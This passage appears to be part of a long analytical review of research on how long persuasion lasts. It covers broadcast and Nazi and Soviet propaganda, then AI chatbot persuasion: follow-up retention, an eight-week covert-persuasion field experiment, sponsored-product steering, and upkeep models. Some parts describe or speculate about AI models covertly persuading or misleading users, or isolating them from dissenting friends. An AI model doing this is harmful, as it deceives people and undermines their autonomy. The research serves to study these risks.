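The viewers' attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and neither did their opinion of CNN. Broockman and Kalla also found no effect on their presidential vote. A month of CNN changed what these viewers knew about that month's news and a little of what they thought about the people in it, but not their party loyalty, which years of Fox and much else in their lives had helped to maintain.

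Two months later, most of the paid group had stopped watching CNN. Lempinen reports that their viewing habits and political opinions had returned almost completely to what they were before. With about 760 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a small lasting effect, such as half a point on the thermometer, but clearly little of the effect remained.

This pattern fits Broockman and Kalla's explanation that Fox and CNN shape opinion largely by leaving things out, and that each further hour on a favourite channel "replenishes" a viewer's partisan beliefs. A viewer who goes back to Fox stops hearing about the subjects on which CNN had changed their mind. However, viewers returned to Fox at the same time as they stopped watching CNN, and the German radio case has the same overlap between the old persuader's return and the new one's end. CNN's effect might have faded just as quickly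 in people who stopped watching television altogether. Testing this would require a third group who stopped watching CNN and did not go back to Fox.

The viewers chose to return, which may matter more than anything that happened during the month. Someone who likes a persuader's company will resume the exposure that sustains its influence on his own once the interruption ends.

### Agitators and block wardens

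Shortly after the election of March 1933, Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, told radio producers that once they had won people over, they were to indoctrinate them "so thoroughly that no one can break away any more" (quoted in Adena et al.). Radio alone could not do that, and the party also had agitators in apartment buildings.

The Nazi party divided towns into blocks and put an unpaid warden in charge of each. A block usually had 40 to 60 households, or roughly 160 to 240 people at four to a household. The warden collected dues and donations, handed out leaflets and noticed who failed to hang out a flag. A wartime account that Adena and colleagues quote also describes wardens helping to install communal radio sets, organizing group listening and reporting neighbours who tuned in to foreign stations.

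The Soviet Communist Party relied more on talk. In *Public Opinion in Soviet Russia* (1950), the American sociologist Alex Inkeles described its agitators, mostly ordinary workers who did this in addition to their regular jobs. An agitator would gather a few workmates during a break, read to them from the newspaper, explain what the latest decree meant for their workshop, and take questions. Before elections, agitators also went door to door. In the years after the war, the party had very roughly two million agitators in a country of about 180 million, or about one for every 90 people.

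These ratios were better than a radio station's, but they left very little time to answer each person's doubts. A warden who spent ten hours a week only on visits would have had 12 minutes a week for each of 50 households, and in practice much of that time was spent collecting money.

The agitators' talk was often poor as well. Many had little training and worked from printed instructions. When someone asked why there was no meat, an honest answer could be dangerous for the agitator, and the official answer convinced few people who had just stood in a queue.

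Fear was another problem, perhaps a worse one. Wardens reported on their neighbours, and agitators passed on what people were saying. Anyone with doubts about the regime would have been foolish to share them with either, so the party's representatives were least likely to hear the doubts that most needed an answer. An AI companion avoids this problem as long as its users believe that their conversations are private. If they began to suspect it of informing on them, they might give it the same polite agreement that people gave the block warden.

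The effect of the visits is hard to isolate because both regimes also controlled the press and punished dissent. People who nodded along with the warden may have agreed with him or just wanted him to leave.

### The baseline for AI

Single messages in human mass persuasion set a low standard for AI to match. An AI conversation would beat a campaign advertisement if a tenth of the conversation's effect remained after two weeks. To match a newspaper opinion piece, the effect would need to last a month or more.

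Persuaders who never stop are harder to use as a benchmark. In Germany and among the Fox viewers, the persuasion ended only when a rival took over the channel or the old favourite came back, and opinions then followed whoever was speaking. Holding the channel therefore gave a persuader powerful but quite fragile influence, since a government could lose its stations in a day. An AI's influence would be harder to undo than theirs if it survived such a change of speaker, or if nobody could make the change.

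## What remains months after one conversation with an AI

A handful of research teams have had an AI argue with people for a few minutes, then questioned the same people weeks or months later. The AI did not contact anyone in between, so these experiments measure a residual effect, but only of very brief persuasion. In most of the larger experiments, about a third of the effect remained after a month, far more than remained two weeks after the campaign advertisements. In the only follow-up as late as ten months, about a seventh remained.

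### After one month

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults chat by text with one of 19 AI language models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for one side of a political issue, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation.

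In the first of three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, researchers followed up with participants a month later. People who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o still showed 36 percent of the original effect for the first of two chats and 42 percent for the second. These figures come from a version that predates the paper's publication in *Science*, and one reader's notes on the published version list the same range.

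Some participants only read a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. They shifted 2.94 points less than those who talked to it, which made the conversation 41 percent more persuasive. These figures imply that the conversation shifted participants by about 10 points, of which roughly 4 remained after a month. The back-and-forth may explain the difference. But a nine-minute conversation also contains much more material than a 200-word message, and the prompts that produced the most factual claims were also the most persuasive.

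Information about each participant made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave the models each participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained them on details such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. The argument for AI upkeep relies on answering each person's doubts, so this result slightly weakens it. However, few new doubts can form during a nine-minute conversation, and an AI that knows its user well might benefit more from that knowledge over several months.

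*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion in three national elections. In the American experiment, an AI argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages, starting from the policy or personal quality the participant cared about most. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

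Lin and colleagues followed up with the American participants more than a month later and estimated that 34 percent of the change remained. They calculated this differently from the retention figures above, by measuring how much of each participant's change of mind during the session was still there at the follow-up. People also shift a few points for other reasons, perhaps because the survey made them think about the election, and this calculation includes those shifts.

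Comparing people who talked to the pro-Harris AI with those who talked to the pro-Trump AI gives an estimate of 26 percent of the original effect remaining, which was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The first estimate falls to 25 percent if the 16 percent of participants who missed the follow-up had reverted fully to their old views. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the remainder at roughly one third, which may be slightly too high.

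Accounts differ on whether these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to a Nature Asia press release (2025), they did. But in the American experiment, Lin and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI was neutral, and disclosed its instructions in a debriefing. If the debriefing came before the follow-up survey, any effect that remained a month later had persisted even though participants had been told the conversation was one-sided. That would be a mild test of counter-persuasion, but without a comparison group that never heard the disclosure, nobody can tell how much of the effect it undid.

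A third experiment found similar retention for prejudice. In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long, sympathetic conversation with a voter and invites them to imagine another person's situation. *Deep canvassing using AI* reports an experiment with 1,111 Americans in which an AI held this kind of conversation about immigration. The conversation reduced anti-immigrant prejudice by 0.13 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15. Five weeks later, 30 to 40 percent of these effects remained. This follow-up came during the 2024 election campaign, when participants were probably hearing many arguments against immigration.

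### After ten months

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up and also measured human persuaders the same way. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world champion debaters and professional canvassers. They argued by text for one of ten British policy proposals, and AI models argued for the same proposals with other people. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more.

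In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the roughly 4,050 participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10). The control group had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Effect right after (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) | 95% confidence interval at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

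The intervals are too wide for the last column to show that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion. If the humans had also retained 14 percent of their effect, they would have had about 1 point left instead of 0.4, which is well within their interval. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (0.5 to 2.4) at the follow-up, but most of that difference could come from its larger effect at the start. So there is no good evidence here that a belief is harder to get rid of because it came from an AI.

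The AI's effect did not fade faster, although the researchers had reason to expect that it would. The AI replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words, which left people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for ten months.

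The follow-up still calls for some caution because the researchers did not preregister it (publicly commit to its design in advance), although they did preregister the experiments themselves. Participants held about four conversations each on average, mostly on different proposals, so many of them talked to an AI persuader more than once. About 31 percent did not answer the later survey, but return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the missing people.

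### How the fading slows down

The follow-ups at one month and at ten months allow a rough check on how the fading proceeds. Suppose first that the effect halves at constant intervals, as in the calculation for advertising. If a share *R* remains after *t* months, the half-life in months is

*t* × ln 2 / ln(1/*R*).

Retention of 36 to 42 percent after one month implies a half-life of 0.7 to 0.8 months, or about three weeks. At that rate, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to at most about 0.002 points after ten months, but the researchers found 1.9 points. The ten-month retention of 14 percent alone implies a half-life of about 3.5 months.

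The uncertainty about the 1.9 points does not explain the difference. Even the bottom of the interval, 0.4 points, would mean a half-life of two months, and the top, 3.3 points, would mean five. The timing doesn't explain it either, because a half-life of 0.8 months would have left less than 0.2 points even if everyone had answered after only five months.

So the fading probably slows down, with most of the effect disappearing in the first weeks and the rest much more gradually. The two projects used different participants, different issues and mostly different AI models, so the later experiment's effects could instead have faded steadily from the start, just more slowly than those in the earlier one. But with a constant half-life of 3.5 months, about 82 percent of the effect would have remained after one month, roughly double what the one-month follow-ups found. Hill and colleagues' data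 on presidential advertising also suggested that fading slows.

The decay can slow in more than one way, and the table compares three simple models. The first has a constant half-life. The second assumes that 14 percent of the effect is permanent and the rest halves every 17 days. In the third, none of the effect is permanent, but 30 percent of it halves every ten months and the rest every 11 days. The half-lives in the last two models were invented to fit the measurements.

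| | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 36–42% | 14% | not known |
| Constant half-life of 0.75 months | 40% | 0.01% | nothing |
| Small permanent part | 39% | 14% | 14% |
| Fast and slow parts | 38% | 15% | 2% |

The last two rows fit the measurements about equally well and differ only in what happens later. In one, the effect of the conversation eventually fades completely without any help, while in the other some of it is permanent. The difference would matter even more for an AI that talks to the same person every week, because the lasting effects could add up. Telling the two apart would take a follow-up after several years, ideally with the same people measured at several points.

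### Follow-ups with other results

Sheen (2025) did question the same people several times, though over a shorter period. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, a chatbot running GPT-3.5 argued about free trade and about legal markets in human kidneys. It used one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian (about overall benefits), deontological (about duties and rights), emotional or narrative. Most of the changes held after one week. When each kind of argument was considered separately, only the narrative ones still had an effect at seven weeks, but when all four kinds were combined, a change remained at 18 weeks.

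The result for stories is only weak evidence that they persuade more lastingly than other arguments. When a sample is split four ways, a shrinking effect can become too small to detect in three of the groups even if it is still there, and the thesis did not find that the type of argument affected persuasiveness overall. The change at 18 weeks is consistent with persuasion fading slowly after the first weeks, even with a fairly primitive chatbot.

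Sheen also found that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If people keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it, someone who wants to talk them out of it may have trouble finding an argument to refute. But people may also remember a conversation vividly because it convinced them, so the memory may not be what preserved the change.

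*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a small study of moral judgments, found that a chatbot's effect did not fade over two weeks. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, were mostly in their early twenties. They rated the immorality of certain acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and 47 participants came back after about two weeks.

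Among those 47, the average rating for acts initially rated high fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had given any low ratings, the average for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over time, but the further change over the two weeks was not statistically significant for either high or low ratings. The chatbot's effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was smaller and less consistent.

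The design also has a weakness. People who give an unusually high or low rating often give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nobody has persuaded them. Since the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, this drift would look like persuasion. Average ratings barely moved for acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot, but high and low ratings could have drifted in opposite directions and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled out this drift as the explanation. Even so, a study of 47 people at one university is too small to outweigh the larger studies.

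At the other extreme, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found almost no effect left after a month. In their experiment, 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The chatbot reduced polarization most when it posed as a supporter of the other party and agreed with the participant. Compared with an agreeing chatbot that posed as a member of the participant's own party, it reduced the gap in participants' warmth toward the two parties by 5.3 points and the gap they saw between the parties' positions on the issue by 9.6 points. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, neither effect was statistically significant.

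These results conflict with the others less than they seem to. The chatbot had not changed participants' own positions on the issue, only their feelings and beliefs about other people, which news and conversations about politics constantly renew. If a third of the 5.3-point effect had lasted, it would have been hard to detect in a sample of this size, although a third of the 9.6-point effect should usually have shown up.

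One effect did last. People who had talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them came to see their party as further from their own view. This shift was 5.4 points at first and 3.9 points at the follow-up, about 73 percent of its original size. Because several outcomes were measured, this one may have lasted by chance. It may also have lasted because it is closer to information than to a feeling, and learning that some people on one's own side think differently may be hard to unlearn.

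In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to either strengthen or weaken participants' stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. If that holds generally, AI might be better at counter-persuasion than at making loyal followers. It might still be able to keep a firm belief from fading, but a three-week experiment would be unlikely to show this because such a belief would fade little in that time.

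### Petitions, donations and loyalty

An AI can make people say they are more likely to vote even when they already support its candidate. In the American election experiment, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI rated themselves 2.4 points more likely. They may not have acted on those intentions, though.

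Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured action more directly. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to get people to sign real petitions, for example against facial recognition or against a rule that limits child benefits. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points over the control group in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

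The researchers also asked how much people supported each petition, to check whether the AIs that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. They found no sign that they did. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). An AI that could mix all the strategies got the most signatures (23.7 points).

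These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't show whether the participants who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They are also imprecise. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 data points is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5, and the second experiment had only eight data points. The difference in who responded is perhaps more persuasive than the correlations. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who already did.

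An AI could therefore get its sympathizers to do a lot for it while surveys showed hardly any persuasion, so the retention figures above are a poor guide to how long loyalty would last.

Signing, like voting, takes little effort, and these people signed straight after the conversation. For a better test, researchers would have to ask for something later, when the AI is no longer present. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes one small test of this kind. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

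About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave. If a seventh of the AI's original effect had survived, as it did for attitudes, the difference would have been 3 pence, which could easily have gone undetected in an experiment of this size. Half the effect, about 11 pence, would have been much less likely to go undetected.

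## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot, and other repeated exposure

In nearly all of those experiments, the AI talked to people only once, for a few minutes. An AI that someone uses every day can return to the subject. How much this adds to the persuasive effect depends on how quickly each conversation's effect fades and on whether later conversations work as well as the first.

### What repeated conversations could do in theory

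The calculation for repeated advertising also works for conversations. If each conversation adds *p* points and a share *s* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the effect right after each conversation levels off at

*p* / (1 − *s*),

and just before the next one it is down to *s* times that.

GPT-4o moved people in Britain by about 10 points, and roughly 40 percent of that effect remained after a month. If people have one conversation a month, each adding 10 points (*p* = 10), and 40 percent of the effect remains from one month to the next (*s* = 0.4), the effect reaches 10, 14 and 15.6 points after the first three conversations. It eventually alternates between 16.7 points just after a conversation and 6.7 just before the next. Once the conversations stop, the effect shrinks by 60 percent a month, the same rate as after a single conversation, leaving about 1 point after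 three months.

In the model, the same share of the effect disappears every month, but the ten-month follow-up suggested that fading slows down. The next table applies all three earlier models of fading to twelve monthly conversations that each add 10 points.

| Model of fading | Right after the twelfth conversation | One month later | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% survives each month | 17 points | 7 points | almost nothing |
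| Fast and slow parts | 34 points | 25 points | 13 points |
| Small permanent part | 29 points | 20 points | 17 points |

In the last two models, which are the two that fit the follow-ups, some of each conversation's effect remains when the next one takes place, so the effects accumulate. In either model, a single conversation leaves about 1.5 points after ten months, but a year of monthly conversations leaves 13 to 17. That would be more than most people in these experiments moved in the first place.

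However, all three rows assume that the twelfth conversation adds as much as the first, which is hard to believe. Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can't move up another 10 points, and the AI will have used its best arguments within the first few months. If each conversation instead adds four fifths as much as the one before, and 40 percent of the effect survives each month, the total effect would peak at 12 points after the second conversation and drop below 2 by the twelfth, even though the conversations continue every month.

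The calculation also leaves out opposing arguments and assumes that the person keeps coming back and that the subject keeps coming up. The most direct test so far of whether AI can maintain a persuasive effect suggests that getting the subject to come up repeatedly is a serious obstacle.

### The eight-week experiment

Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the experiment with Fox News viewers, has since tested a chatbot that people used for two months. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people, posted online on 26 November 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups:

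- The first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy. It did this only when the topic came up naturally.
- The second group used the same kind of chatbot without the hidden instructions.
- The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, and afterwards had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

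The 21 points come from a yes-or-no question, so they are not directly comparable with the 13 or so that the strongest AI persuaders achieved on 0–100 scales. A person who moves from slightly against a policy to slightly in favour counts as a complete switch on a yes-or-no question but may move only a few points on a scale. The SD figures are safer for comparison.

The covert effect may well have been zero. If the three groups were equally large, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about ±0.085 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that margin, perhaps by a third or more. But even at the top of the unadjusted range, around 0.12 SD, the covert effect would be only a third as large as the open conversation's.

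The timing probably favoured the open conversation, which came at the end. The researchers may have measured its effect while it was fresh, whereas some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old. The abstract doesn't give the interval between the conversation and the survey or mention a later follow-up. Still, timing can explain only part of the gap. If 40 percent of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, it would be 0.14 SD, four times the covert effect. At the retention rate found after ten months, it would be about 0.05 SD.

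A bigger uncertainty is how often the chatbot had a chance to argue its position, which the abstract doesn't report. If the policy came up once a week, and the effect of each exchange faded at the rate measured in the one-month follow-ups, each exchange added about 0.008 SD. That is roughly a 45th of the open conversation's effect, and would mean that covert persuasion is weak even when the topic comes up. If the policy came up only once, four weeks before the final survey, the same rate of fading implies that the exchange added about 0.08 SD, more than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. That would be a fairly large effect for a passing remark, and the experiment would mainly have found that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

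### Why the covert effect was so small

Kalla concludes that experiments that assign people to an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots cannot force their users into one. This builds on an argument from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They borrowed the political scientist John Zaller's idea that a person must first receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. Survey experiments ensure the first step by paying people to sit through the message. Chen and colleagues asked whether chatbots would still be a cheaper way to persuade large numbers of voters than ordinary campaigning once both steps were counted. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the difficulty of getting people to engage with a chatbot limits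 its effect outside a study.

Another possible explanation, that persuasion is weaker when it is hidden, is unlikely, because other experiments suggest that secrecy helps a persuader a little or makes no difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 British adults, found that people were persuaded less when they learned of the chatbot's persuasive purpose. *Just the Facts* (2026), in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, found no detectable difference when participants were told in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning reduced the effect by about 1.8 points, with an interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more.

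Hidden persuasion can also have large effects when the topic is already under discussion. The Hong Kong students whose moral judgments shifted in Teng and colleagues' experiment did not know the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated it as no more convincing than a neutral one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that helped people choose a product, with one in five items randomly marked as sponsored. When a conventional search page placed the sponsored items prominently, people chose one 22.4 percent of the time, hardly more than the 20 percent expected by chance. With every version of the chatbot, people chose sponsored items more often than chance would predict, and the effect was much larger when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade actively. Even among people who knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain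 products, more than half chose a sponsored one.

Those people had come to choose a product, so the chatbot could talk about products for the whole conversation. A chatbot helping someone with a spreadsheet has far fewer chances to promote an economic policy, because it has to wait for the subject to come up. Even then, it can't say much without revealing its aim. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI beat human experts mainly because it could supply information faster, and a covert persuader has to give up most of that advantage.

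A company could let its chatbot raise the subject. Companion apps could do this more naturally than assistants, since it isn't odd for a friend to mention the news. The chatbot would get many more chances to argue, but users might notice the pattern and get annoyed or leave. The eight-week experiment did not test that trade-off.

Economists and political scientists had already been asking why AI persuasion seemed so much weaker outside experiments. Eight days before the results appeared, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that if campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also expected the ability to be harder to turn into real influence than the experiments suggest.

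The eight-week result is better evidence for this view than the absence of known cases. If a widely used assistant shifted opinion by a point or two in the same direction everywhere, few people would notice, because there would be no control group. It is also unclear how many campaigns have seriously tried to shift opinion this way. Kalla's eight-week experiment had a control group and a chatbot set up to persuade, and it still found very little effect.

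But the experiment tested how well an AI can convert people who have not asked to be converted. Upkeep starts with someone who is already persuaded. A man recently convinced that a new diet will cure his arthritis will bring up the diet himself, probably several times a week, along with his doubts about it, so the AI does not have to wait for its chance or hide what it is doing. The experiment also covered only one policy, in which most participants presumably had little personal stake, and the chatbot was not a companion they had become attached to. Its result should therefore lower estimates of how easily assistants could covertly win people over, but it is much weaker evidence about how well they could keep people persuaded.

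### Whether later conversations work as well as the first

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that an AI became less persuasive over time, while human persuaders did not. In their main experiment, people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice.

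| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's lead was largest when it was misleading people. But its influence declined over the course of the quiz, which Liu and colleagues link to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. The quiz takers had reason to watch for unreliability, because they knew from the start that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

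If the same thing happened to an AI that talked to someone every week, the assumption of equal doses would fail in the way that matters most for maintaining a belief. But it might happen more slowly. Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which is likely to lose a person's trust. An assistant that gives sound advice on recipes, tax forms and train times, and misleads its user on only one subject, would give the user far less reason for suspicion. Barnes expected an assistant to earn trust this way. All ten exchanges also took place in one sitting and covered different questions, so the quiz measured growing distrust of a persuader, not whether a familiar argument can sustain the same belief for months.

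Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected data closer to this in *Talk2AI*. In spring 2025, Italian adults talked to the same AI model once a week for four weeks about the same topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation). After each ten-turn conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how firmly they still held their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would give to a related charity rather than keep.

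The results need careful interpretation because the AI did not argue for a fixed position. Hidden instructions told it to point out fallacies in what the person first wrote and never to let them change the subject. The website encouraged people to challenge the AI by asking for details, offering counterarguments or questioning its certainty. Researchers can use these data to compare how influential the first and fourth arguments with an AI felt, but not to calculate a persuasion effect, because no group answered the same questions for four weeks without talking to an AI. If a person's convictions stayed at 80 all month, the AI might have had no effect, or it might have prevented a decline.

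Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four weeks, and 770 remained after quality checks. Many of the others may have had technical trouble or been busy, but even among people who had signed up for a study, fewer than a third came back three times to debate an AI that kept to one topic. An AI meant to maintain a belief through regular debate would have to be more engaging than this one. Those who did return may have been unusually interested in the topic or fond of the AI, so an average for the 770 can't be applied to everyone who started.

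### Strengthening a belief a person already holds

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* is the experiment that comes closest to testing reinforcement. It randomly assigned 1,968 people to conversations in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen their stated view, tried to weaken it, or discussed something non-political. GPT-4 reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days and showed no sign of increasing it.

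Other experiments also suggest that AI has more effect on people who initially disagree with it. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that the chatbots in the three-country election experiments were especially good at softening the views of opposition voters. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found something similar in spoken conversations, though less consistently. Participants rated their opinion on an 11-point scale from "not far enough" to "too far". An AI arguing for "not far enough" moved them almost one point in that direction compared with a control group, while one arguing for "too far" moved them 0.4 points the other way. The effect was stronger among people who initially disagreed with the AI in the "not far enough" condition and in a third condition where the AI had no side to argue for, but not in the "too far" condition.

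Part of the explanation is probably that a person who is already at 9 out of 10 can rise only one point but fall nine. People who hold a view also tend to know the usual arguments for it, so an AI that repeats them adds little, whereas the arguments on the other side may be new. A third reason is Berger and Luckmann's point that doubts become more real in conversation. Asking someone to explain why they are so sure can make them less sure, whatever the asker intended.

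If weakening a belief is much easier than strengthening it, a friend or another AI could weaken an AI-instilled belief more in one evening than the original AI could restore it the next. The argument that an AI can maintain the belief through continued persuasion would then depend on the AI keeping that friend away.

However, upkeep only has to stop a person's confidence from falling, and the views that people already held before the GPT-4 experiment would hardly have faded in three weeks anyway. A newly acquired belief, by contrast, typically loses more than half its strength in the first month.

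Reinforcement may also affect what people do, and a survey question about confidence would not measure that. For example, an AI got existing supporters to sign petitions.

To test upkeep properly, researchers would first persuade all participants of something new. They would then randomly assign half of them to short weekly conversations in which an AI answered any doubts that had come up, and the other half to weekly conversations with it about something else. Halfway through, some people in each group would hear a good argument against the new belief. Comparing the groups at that point would show how much upkeep protects a belief while the conversations continue. Surveys one month and six months after the conversations ended would show whether the protected belief faded any more slowly. None of the experiments in this section combined these steps.

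### How much personalization adds

Evidence is mixed on whether personalized messages work better than generic ones. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI characters that promote environmentally friendly behaviour, cites research in which messages tailored to a person's psychology outperformed generic ones. Liu and colleagues cite similar findings in their review of earlier work.

Experiments that directly compared tailoring with a good generic approach found a much smaller benefit from tailoring. Using personal information added 0.43 points on average in Hackenburg and colleagues' large British experiments. In Argyle (2025), all four kinds of AI persuasion changed attitudes and shifted support towards candidates who agreed with the message, but tailoring the message to the recipient or having people interact with the AI was not much more effective than one generic message.

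The two studies disagree about how much interaction adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than in written messages. The gain was larger for the newer GPT-4.5, which was 52 percent more persuasive in conversation, a difference of 3.6 points. A smaller experiment could miss a difference of that size, or its researchers could reasonably describe it as not much. Conversation also adds less if the generic message already covers the objections that most people have.

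The studies agree on tailoring, and their results are evidence against the popular idea that an AI could use someone's profile to find the one argument that person can't resist. Most people's reasons for opposing a policy are probably quite similar, so a strong general argument will address them.

Over several years, an AI might learn that a user stopped trusting a certain newspaper after it got a story about her town wrong, or that she gives way when her brother is mentioned. The tailoring experiments used far less information, only about as much as a questionnaire collects. The eight-week experiment gave a chatbot more time with each person, but if its results are explained by how few opportunities the chatbot had to argue, knowing its users better could hardly have helped.

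These experiments measured how much tailoring adds to *p*, the immediate effect of a conversation, but the upkeep formula also suggests that *s*, the share of the effect that survives until the next conversation, matters more. With monthly conversations, raising *p* from 10 points to 10.43 raises the peak effect only from 16.7 points to 17.4. If tailoring instead raised *s* from 0.4 to 0.6, the peak would rise to 25 points. An AI could plausibly do that by preparing its user for objections she is about to hear, for example from a brother she is visiting that weekend. Testing this would require a follow-up that compares how fast the effects of tailored and generic persuasion fade.

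## Conspiracy beliefs talked down, talked up and corrected by AI

Believers in the same conspiracy theory often have different reasons for it. Of two men who think NASA faked the moon landing, one may point to photographs in which the flag seems to wave, while the other distrusts the government in general. A chatbot can ask each person for their reasons and reply to them, which a leaflet can't do. This makes conspiracy theories a good test of whether personalized replies change minds for longer than general arguments do. In some experiments, researchers also had one AI talk people into a conspiracy theory and then a second AI try to talk them out of it.

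### Answering each believer's own reasons

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. They gave these answers to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and instructed it to change each person's mind. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. The control group talked to the same AI about an unrelated topic.

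Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory ended up below 50, on the doubting side of the scale.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months. By the two-month survey, belief had changed by 0.03 points since the end of the conversation, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so at least 86 percent of the effect probably remained. Even if the 14 percent of participants who dropped out had fully returned to their old beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points, about three quarters of the original. By comparison, political persuasion by AI typically lost more than half of its effect in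 the first month.

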